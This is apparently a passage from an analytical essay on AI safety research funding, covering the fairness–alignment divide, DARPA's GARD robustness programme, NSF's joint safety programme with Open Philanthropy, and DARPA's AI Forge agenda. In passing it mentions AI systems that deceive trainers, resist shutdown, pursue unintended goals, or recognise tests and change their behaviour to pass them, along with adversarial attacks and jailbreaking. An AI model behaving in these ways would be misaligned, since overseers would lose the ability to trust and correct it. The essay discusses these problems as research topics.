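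*From paperclips to bombs* uses a text classifier to track how members of an online community discussed AI risk. They turned towards more tangible dangers after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and shifted further, though by less, after the release of GPT-4. This suggests that new technology could change what people discussed without a new call for proposals.

Expert review probably affected how people described their research more than it prevented research on unfamiliar subjects. FLI's review panel worked much like NSF's, and it funded MIRI. NSF's reviewers supported laboratories that wrote about value alignment, partly through a robotics programme. This matches CSET's finding that reward learning belongs to robotics by citation. Researchers who could present their work as robotics had a way into government funding, which those working on abstract reasoning mostly lacked.

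**Eligibility and overhead rules** explain less, because funding did not split sharply between independent groups backed by philanthropy and universities backed by government. Philanthropies did fund independent groups such as MIRI and Redwood Research, but nearly all the grants from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call went to universities or similar institutes. DARPA also hired companies and non-profits such as SRI International. Universities add a charge for buildings and administration to outside grants, and foundations often pay a lower rate than federal agencies do. That could have made universities less keen on philanthropic grants, but Berkeley and Stanford still accepted them.

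If social networks kept the communities apart, funding would have followed personal ties even when both communities worked on similar problems. Open Philanthropy's early grants support this explanation, since its staff found most of them through conversation. DARPA's applicant workshops and regular team meetings would have created separate ties. Personal ties can also explain why interpretability researchers in the alignment community had a different audience from DARPA's explainability teams, although both studied what happens inside neural networks.

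The evidence suggests that older academic divisions and different missions were the main causes of the separation, and that social networks then kept people apart. Funding more likely widened existing gaps than created them. Its effect should be easiest to see among students, who are still choosing a subject. A good test would compare the later topics, co-authors and vocabulary of students who narrowly won one of Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowships with those of students who narrowly missed one. None of the studies of citations, co-authors and texts includes that comparison.

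### The dispute over near-term and long-term work

Some critics think long-term safety research takes limited attention, talent and money away from better uses. They say people who already suffer from discriminatory software have to wait while researchers study disasters that may never happen. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

The argument that AI safety drew resources away from fairness research doesn't fit these programmes' funding very well. Open Philanthropy chose its causes by the size of the worst outcomes, so its alignment budget would probably not have gone to fairness otherwise, and fairness had substantial donors of its own. The argument is more plausible for attention, since a minister who spends an hour on superintelligence can't spend it on benefit claims, but nobody has a good measure of how much attention was diverted this way.

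A complaint in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that engineers who want to improve a model may not know what to do with a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity". This is sometimes fair, but it doesn't apply to a large part of the research. For example, Suriyakumar and colleagues' test checks whether giving a medical model patients' age and sex makes its predictions worse for any group, which is at least as precise as most proposals in alignment.

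People on the safety side don't all agree either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more objected to such standard views than the author had expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion in the field, but *From paperclips to bombs* gives some support from a larger group. Most authors in the online community it studied wrote about the full range of risks and did not split into camps.

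Separation causes problems even for people who dislike both complaints. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers who divide fairness from alignment can miss problems that involve both. They may also rediscover ideas that the other field already has. For example, handling fog in a drone's photographs and rural patients in a hospital's data can require the same mathematics.

One argument for specialisation is that the problems often differ in their details. Dietterich and his co-authors warned that their guarantee about unfamiliar insects makes no sense against an attacker, who can change tactics in response. Attacks therefore need separate research. A small group with its own standards can also pursue an idea before it has an obvious use. In 2017, Paul Christiano and others were training simulated robots from people's comparisons of short clips, and companies later used the same basic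 method to train chatbots. A panel that wanted immediate benefits might have turned it down.

Specialists still need someone outside the group to check their work. Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI is a warning, because few people were qualified to judge the research and most of those who tried were unimpressed. FAccT's papers at least went through peer review, and DARPA's teams had an outside evaluator.

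One way to reduce the conflict is to define AI safety more broadly. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Fairness research would then be part of the field, and nobody would have to settle which harms are worst before deciding who belongs. This definition seems right, but it wouldn't settle how to divide a budget, because a funder would still have to compare a certain small harm with an unlikely enormous one.

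Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the fields can deal with each other: attack, avoid, coexist politely, or look for common problems while being open about disagreements. They recommend the last. Roytburg and Miller suggest a concrete version of it, a benchmark that requires a model both to resist "jailbreaking" (prompts that trick it into breaking its rules) and to treat groups equally.

The two requirements can conflict, which is a good reason to measure them together. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests in standard English and 6 per cent in a regional dialect. Making the filter stricter would stop more attacks but might raise those rates to 4 and 12 per cent. A safety researcher who looked only at attacks would record an improvement, while a fairness researcher would see that the gap between the two rates had doubled from 4 percentage points to 8.

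Some researchers have also set up a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, to bring the two fields together. Its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks, according to Roytburg and Miller.

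## The joint safety programme of 2023

In February 2023, NSF announced a programme on safe AI with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The programme is the closest thing to a test of whether a government agency and a philanthropic funder could describe the problem in one document and attract researchers from both communities. They wrote the document, but most of the grants went to researchers from one community.

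### Attacks on neural networks

Both kinds of funder had already paid for research on adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to fool a network. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's network read it as a 45 mph speed limit. It called such attacks an "acute safety challenge" and started a four-year programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD).

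These attacks work because a network adds up many small effects. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.05, so a network can do well on noisy images and still be easy to fool.

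In its call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the agency described one defence, adversarial training, as promising. For each training image, x, a program looks for the change, δ, that most increases the network's error, with no pixel changing by more than a small limit, ε. Engineers then choose the weights, w, that make this worst case as small as possible on average:

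minimise over w: average of [ max error(w, x + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε ]

DARPA objected that this method is slow and protects only against the type of change used in training. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so it falls outside the limit. DARPA wanted general defences, including some against attackers who know every weight in the network and others against attackers who can't send it test images. It barred teams from inventing new attacks, and no team could both build defences and run the evaluation. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the results include a public testbed, a software toolbox and a set of images for testing defences against printed patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA also handed new defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

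Open Philanthropy's grants on the subject in 2021 were much smaller. It gave $330,000 over three years to Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and the same amount to David Wagner of Berkeley. Dimitris Tsipras of Stanford received $330,792, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* lists an identical grant. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists $320,000 for Robin Jia, who also studied inputs unlike the training data. Aditi Raghunathan, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, received $87,829. The six grants total about $1.7 million.

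DARPA was worried about an enemy attacking AI systems, while Open Philanthropy funded the work "as a means to improve AI safety". Hendrycks and colleagues had explained the connection in 2021: a system that learns by maximising a network's score can exploit the same errors as an attacker. The research was similar enough for one paper to have both kinds of funder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges a gift from Open Philanthropy and money from NSF, DARPA and IARPA, but doesn't name the DARPA programme.

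### What the call asked for

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. That would be a quarter of the total, and NSF presumably paid the rest, but its call for proposals doesn't give the split.

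This arrangement was close to Nicholas Weber's 2019 recommendation to Amazon that it simply give NSF the money. Researchers received one NSF grant and had no separate contract with the donor. NSF managed the review and chose the winners. However, unlike Amazon, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and see the proposals. Their employees could not take part in any proposal.

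NSF began from the view that a good score on a fixed test set gives little assurance about how a system will behave in unprecedented conditions. It accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". Researchers could instead generate test data systematically from realistic conditions, as long as their assumptions about those conditions were suitably pessimistic.

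Each applicant had to define safety for a whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and provide a way to check it. For the landing drone, the definition might be "the drone never comes down on a person". A precise version could limit the probability to one in a million landings, in winds below 10 metres per second. The applicant would need a plan to test this with simulations, prototypes and real equipment. NSF returned proposals for larger projects without review if they didn't include experiments on a real system.

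NSF asked for robustness to extreme events, and for monitoring that could detect unexpected hazards or strange behaviour after deployment. It also thought researchers might sometimes need to examine a model's internal workings to find behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. The programme would succeed if developers could explain informally why a system was safe in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This combination is close to an assurance case, although NSF didn't use the term.

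NSF excluded research that improves safety only by raising accuracy on standard tasks. It also excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, so the joint programme left out the subject that government and philanthropic funders had most recently both supported. NSF gave no reason, but it had other programmes on computer security and may have wanted to avoid duplicating them.

### Whose vocabulary it was

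Most of NSF's distinctive phrases have a recognisable counterpart in one tradition or the other.

| Wording in the call | Closest earlier use |
|---|---|
| "learning-enabled systems" | DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme |
| "environmental assumptions" and "safety specification" | Formal verification |
| "limited assurance" | Safety engineering |
| "unknown unknowns" | Both traditions, including Thomas Dietterich's FLI project |
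| "unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" | Machine learning, where several funders supported it |
| "reverse-engineering" the "internal logic of learned models" | Chris Olah's description of interpretability for Open Philanthropy in 2021 |
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | Alignment research |

The last phrase is the clearest borrowing. Open Philanthropy's 2021 alignment call had described a system that behaves well in training and then skilfully pursues the wrong objective in an unfamiliar situation. The phrase was less useful in ordinary safety engineering, which mostly deals with systems that fail at their task. These similarities don't establish who wrote which sentence, though.

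The programme is weighted towards safety engineering. It clearly includes only one of Open Philanthropy's four research directions from 2021, interpretability. NSF's programme description doesn't contain the word "alignment" or mention systems that seek power, deceive their trainers or resist shutdown. The programme's two main themes are robustness and monitoring. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" has headings for both, but it also has one for alignment.

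Supporters of the programme described it differently to different audiences. Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for intelligent systems, told Federal News Network about applying lessons from bridges and airplanes to software. He wanted software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt", the idea behind DARPA's continual assurance. On LessWrong, the post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* announced the programme "after a year of negotiation" and called Open Philanthropy's support essential. The Alignment Forum version does not mention bridges and quotes the passages on reverse-engineering models and detecting anomalies.

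NSF's rule about accuracy excluded projects whose safety benefit came mainly from better standard performance. A project with a separate safety benefit could still qualify even if it also made models more capable. The post also interpreted the rule as excluding research that would make AI much more capable, a common worry among alignment researchers. A commenter disagreed, and the rule's wording supports the commenter.

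One award is unusually direct evidence that researchers adopt a funder's words. The abstract of CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats NSF's sentence about fixed test sets almost exactly, with "high-stakes" changed to "complex". But the project's title describes combining two established approaches to machine learning, so the researchers may have changed their introduction more than their research plans.

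### The awards

In the first round, NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned.

| Main subject | Projects | Lead institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and learning-based control | 7 | Princeton; Michigan; Pennsylvania (two); Illinois; Virginia; Nebraska |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
| Electric power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech |
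| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

The Nebraska project, with Augusta University, is typical of the largest group. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* defines a safe autonomous system as one that meets its requirements and avoids hazards such as hitting pedestrians. The researchers planned to give both yes-or-no answers and measures of how safe a system is. Suppose a car's stopping distance could be anywhere from 20 to 32 metres, and a pedestrian is 30 metres away. A yes-or-no check can show that a collision is possible, but not whether the car would need more than 30 metres in one case out of a hundred or in half of them. The percentage is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing how often each road condition occurs.

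Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois worked on AI that produces its output in sequence, as a chatbot does with words. They planned to verify that such a system obeys safety constraints, and to enforce them. Testing every output is impossible, because with 50,000 possible words at each step there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 words. A simple rule, such as never printing a patient's name, can be enforced by blocking any word that would break it. A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder to enforce because no list of words defines harm. NSF's summary includes promises to prevent discrimination and to "align AI systems with human values", so this one project used the language of verification, fairness and alignment. Such summaries describe intentions and tend to be optimistic, so this one is weak evidence that the researchers did all three.

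Most of the grantees came from the assurance side, working in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for them at the University of Pennsylvania. Both of Pennsylvania's awards involved members of its robotics laboratory, according to Mallon's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (2023). Among the projects closest to Open Philanthropy's interests was Harvard's, on keeping generative AI from straying from its intended behaviour in the "near and long term".

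Alur's workshop brought in researchers on language models and the theory of machine learning because the grantees didn't cover those subjects. Participants discussed safety in relation to a system's physical state, its attackers and the people around it. None of these categories is mainly about a system that pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The workshop's report lists four communities that should work together, and alignment researchers aren't one of them. But its references include "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark co-wrote, so some of the alignment literature had reached this group.

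NSF's requirements may explain part of the imbalance. A researcher who verifies drones can easily name a safety property and test it on a real machine, but this is harder for a future system that deceives its trainers. Alignment researchers may also not have applied, or may have applied and lost. Only NSF and its partners could see the rejected proposals. Whatever the reason, adding philanthropic money and some alignment vocabulary to a government call wasn't enough to produce an even mix of grantees.

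### What came after the partnership

NSF selected more projects in 2024, and then the programme ended. NSF now lists it as archived, with no sign of a renewal. One project under the partnership runs until July 2027 and tests its methods on small autonomous racing cars, according to the grant-listing site GrantEngine. Alur and the other workshop participants argued for a new government programme on AI safety, partly because companies find it hard to make money from safety.

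The next joint programme had no philanthropic partner. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended that DARPA lead a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The plan's reason, as quoted by Breaking Defense, was that developers often can't explain a language model's output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), congressional staff described control as keeping AI systems under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China.

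Only part of this vocabulary came from philanthropic funders. DARPA had been working on adversarial robustness since at least 2019. "Control" was one of FLI's four headings in 2015, and interpretability was one of Open Philanthropy's research directions in 2021, whereas DARPA had deliberately chosen the word "explainable" in 2016.

DARPA and its partners went further in the programme that followed, AI Forge. Its research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), covers misalignment, scalable oversight and "goal misgeneralization", in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to Open Philanthropy's definition of alignment. Many alignment researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, for ways to stay safe even if a system is working against the people in charge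 of it.

The agenda covers that narrower problem too. DARPA wants secure "sandboxes" that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent itself may be untrustworthy. It also warns that capable agents may learn to recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Philanthropic funders had paid for most such research before, so the government has taken up some of the field's problems as well as its terminology.

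DARPA also kept its older concerns. It wants interpretability tools that help operators predict and audit a model's behaviour, much as it wanted explanations for drone operators in 2016. It also wants tests of AI agents to provide evidence for an "assurance case" that includes monitoring and containment. The agency still uses the term "high-assurance" elsewhere, as in the 2026 call described in Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

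It is hard to say how much credit philanthropic funders deserve for the change. They had supported research on these problems for years, and the LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. But eight leading AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped set the agenda, and they could have supplied the same terms. The technology had also changed, and an agency that plans to use AI agents has a practical reason to ask whether they will follow instructions, regardless of who first described the problem.

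Britain used the disputed word "alignment" openly. In 2025 the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up an "Alignment Project" with philanthropic and company partners. In August 2026, AI Forge's forum had 129 participating institutions but no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.
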